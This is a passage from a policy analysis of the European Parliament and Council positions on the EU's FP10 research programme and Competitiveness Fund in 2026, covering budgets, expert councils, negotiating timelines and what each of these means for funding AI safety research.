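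AI safety researchers could benefit from such a council, but only if a member knew their field. Its thirty members would have to cover everything from cancer to batteries, and perhaps five or six would be experts in digital technology. A single member who understood AI evaluation could point out a gap before the Commission fixed the budget, which would be much easier than persuading 15 governments to block a work programme afterwards. The council's seats for civil society are also an advantage over the Commission's planned stakeholders' board, which does not guarantee any.

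The committee supported "strong budget guarantees" for the ERC and the European Innovation Council (EIC) and opposed any weakening of their independence. A guarantee for the ERC would protect the part of FP10 where AI safety researchers depend least on the Commission's choice of topics. The committee also kept Ehler's two fast-track schemes, one for excellent research and one for innovation.

The Brussels Times' report does not mention AI or the thematic annex, but it covers only the main changes, so a smaller amendment on trustworthy AI may have passed. The vote totals are for each position as a whole and do not show whether members rejected such an amendment.

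### Parliament's opinion on the specific programme

The committee adopted its opinion on the specific programme the same day. Repasi, a German Social Democrat, supported more scientific autonomy for the ERC. According to The Brussels Times, he argued that researchers can best tell which questions will prove most valuable in the long run.

Repasi's draft from March also covered partnerships, which matter to AI because Adra's partnership with the Commission influences the current calls. Partners would have to set up planning platforms led by experts, which would prepare detailed funding plans and divide the work, according to ERA-LEARN's *Draft Reports on the Proposal for FP10 from the European Parliament* (2026). Any renewal or extension would first require an independent evaluation. The evaluators of an AI partnership could ask how much of the money had gone to safety, but without a target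 for safety they would have nothing to compare the answer with.

### What did the committee want from the ECF?

The committee asked for €264.35 billion for the ECF, about €30 billion more than the Commission had proposed. It also wanted a "flexibility reserve" of €10.11 billion for unforeseen challenges. The reserve might pay for urgent testing after a serious AI accident, although officials could argue that such an accident was foreseeable and so doesn't qualify.

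Committee members were willing to protect particular subjects. According to The Brussels Times, they proposed:

- a dedicated budget and governance structure for critical raw materials;
- a separate section for energy infrastructure;
- a specific programme for defence research and innovation;
- an investment instrument for housing, energy efficiency and social projects.

The report mentions no comparable change for AI or for the Digital Leadership chapter. If the digital window grew at the same rate as the whole fund, it would rise from €51.5 billion to around €58 billion, but the committee may have divided the increase differently.

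The defence programme would cover early research, finance for start-ups, and applied research linked to military needs, so it could change where some AI safety researchers look for money. In his FP10 draft, Ehler had removed the passage on special EIC support for defence and dual-use start-ups. A start-up that tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks might therefore find more money in the ECF than at the EIC. There, it would probably face stricter limits on foreign partners and on publishing its results.

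The April draft by Ehler and Nica set the general direction. They wanted a clearer path from FP10's research results to their use in industry, according to SwissCore's *Shaping the next MFF* (2026). They also warned against spreading the fund over too many topics, according to Agence Europe's *ECF should support projects with Union added value*. The draft's full title repeats the Commission's plan to repeal the Digital Europe law, which contains binding ethical requirements for AI.

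### Where do Parliament and the Council differ on AI?

Parliament and the Council disagree more about who should choose AI research topics than about AI safety itself. The table compares the Council's June 2026 texts with Parliament's latest known version on each point.

| Point | Council, June 2026 | Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Planning of AI research calls | In a part of the ECF's work programmes | In FP10's own work programmes (Ehler's draft, March 2026) |
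| Influence on priorities | Mainly member states | At least 30 independent experts (committee position, November 2026) |
| Description of digital research | A reference to the ECF's chapters | An annex to the FP10 regulation, still empty (Ehler's draft, March 2026) |
| Wording on AI | A recital on its ethical and human-centric use | None in the recitals (Ehler's draft, March 2026) |
| FP10 budget | Undecided | €200 billion (committee position, November 2026) |

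Governments are unlikely to give up much influence to experts. In a note on its compromise text, the Council of the EU (2026) lists first among the main changes a stronger role for member states in setting priorities. Parliament's negotiators could accept this and still ask for experts to write the individual calls, because governments would keep their power to block a work programme under Ehler's draft.

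A compromise on planning also looks possible, because both Ehler and the Council wanted the committees for FP10 and the ECF to hold joint meetings. Negotiators could give FP10 its own work programmes, as Ehler wanted, and use the joint meetings to coordinate them with industrial spending. AI researchers would then deal mainly with research officials, but could still tell the ECF's officials when a new test was ready for use.

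If Parliament insists on its annex, negotiators will also have to decide what to write under the digital heading. They could apply the words "ethical" and "human-centric" from the Council's recital to AI research in general. This would cost nothing and should not be very controversial, since ministers have already accepted the words in another context. However, it would not guarantee any money for research on evaluation or alignment.

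### Why can't they start negotiating?

Negotiations on FP10 can begin only once Parliament has approved its mandate in plenary and the member states have adopted theirs, including overall funding levels. The member states' mandate depends on the multiannual financial framework (MFF). EERA, an alliance of energy research organisations, relayed a warning that talks on the ECF could complicate matters further because they involve finance ministries, which do not usually deal with research.

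The committee voted in November, two months later than planned. The Council's note from June 2026 gives 10 September as the planned date, with a plenary vote between 5 and 8 October. After voting, the committee expected Parliament to approve the FP10 mandate at a later session and the ECF mandate between 23 and 26 November. European Parliament Research's summary of the 23–26 November session lists a debate on the MFF and several votes on other laws, but neither mandate. The ECF mandate may still have taken effect on time, because Parliament's rules allow a mandate to take effect without a vote if too few members object.

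Parliament and the member states' leaders also disagree widely on the size of the MFF. Parliament's Budgets Committee wanted 10% more than the Commission proposed, shared evenly between the three main headings for EU priorities. It set the total at 1.27% of the EU's gross national income, with repayments for the pandemic recovery fund on top, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU long-term budget*. António Costa's draft deal of November would cut the Commission's figure by 10%. The two positions differ by close to €400 billion on a budget of almost €2 trillion.

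Members condemned the proposed cut and threatened to reject the deal if leaders agreed to the cut, according to Euronews' *MEPs warn Costa* (2026). The threat is serious because the MFF needs Parliament's consent. But Parliament can only accept or reject the MFF as a whole, and a rejection would delay the programmes it wants to enlarge.

The choice of topics matters more to AI safety than the size of the budget. If every theme grew or shrank at the same rate, one per cent of collaborative digital research funding would be €193 million under Parliament's FP10 budget and €152 million after Costa's cut, a difference of about €6 million a year. Safety researchers would gain much more from a fixed one per cent share than from the larger budget without one.

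### What would a late deal do to the calls planned for January 2028?

Lawmakers should adopt the FP10 regulation before the summer of 2027 to leave enough time to prepare for a start on 1 January 2028, according to Martel Innovate's *EU Council agrees negotiating position on next research framwork programme FP10* (2026). Without an MFF deal in early 2027, they would have very little time to settle the disputes over work programmes and experts.

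A delay in adopting the two regulations could also delay the three universities' project. For example, if lawmakers adopted both in June 2027, the Commission could approve a digital work programme in the autumn, open an AI call in January 2028 and close it in April. If the grant agreement took another seven months, the universities could start work in November 2028. If lawmakers finished in March 2028 and every later step took just as long, the project would not start until August 2029. By then, the researchers would probably have to replace the models they had planned to study.

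Officials can shorten a delay by drafting calls while lawmakers are still negotiating. They did so for the current programme, whose laws date from April and May 2021. The main work programme followed in June, nearly six months after the programme's official start, but the ERC had already opened its first calls in February. Something similar could happen in 2028, so a researcher applying to the ERC might lose less time than a consortium waiting for a digital call.

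Ehler's system would be harder to launch quickly because the Commission would first have to appoint the councils and recruit full-time experts, who would then need time to consult researchers and companies. Negotiators might have to let officials write the first calls the old way and bring in the experts for the second work programme.

A rushed start would probably be bad for a new or small subject, because officials short of time are likely to reuse topics from earlier calls or choose very broad ones. AI safety advocates could use the extra months to propose a well-defined topic, but they would have to do so while the Commission was still drafting, before the law was final.

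Existing grants would continue, because projects funded under Horizon Europe 2021–2027 can run beyond the end of the programme. The teams most at risk are those whose money runs out in 2028. A large university could perhaps pay a few researchers for another year, but a small non-profit might have to let its researchers go before the first call for proposals opened.
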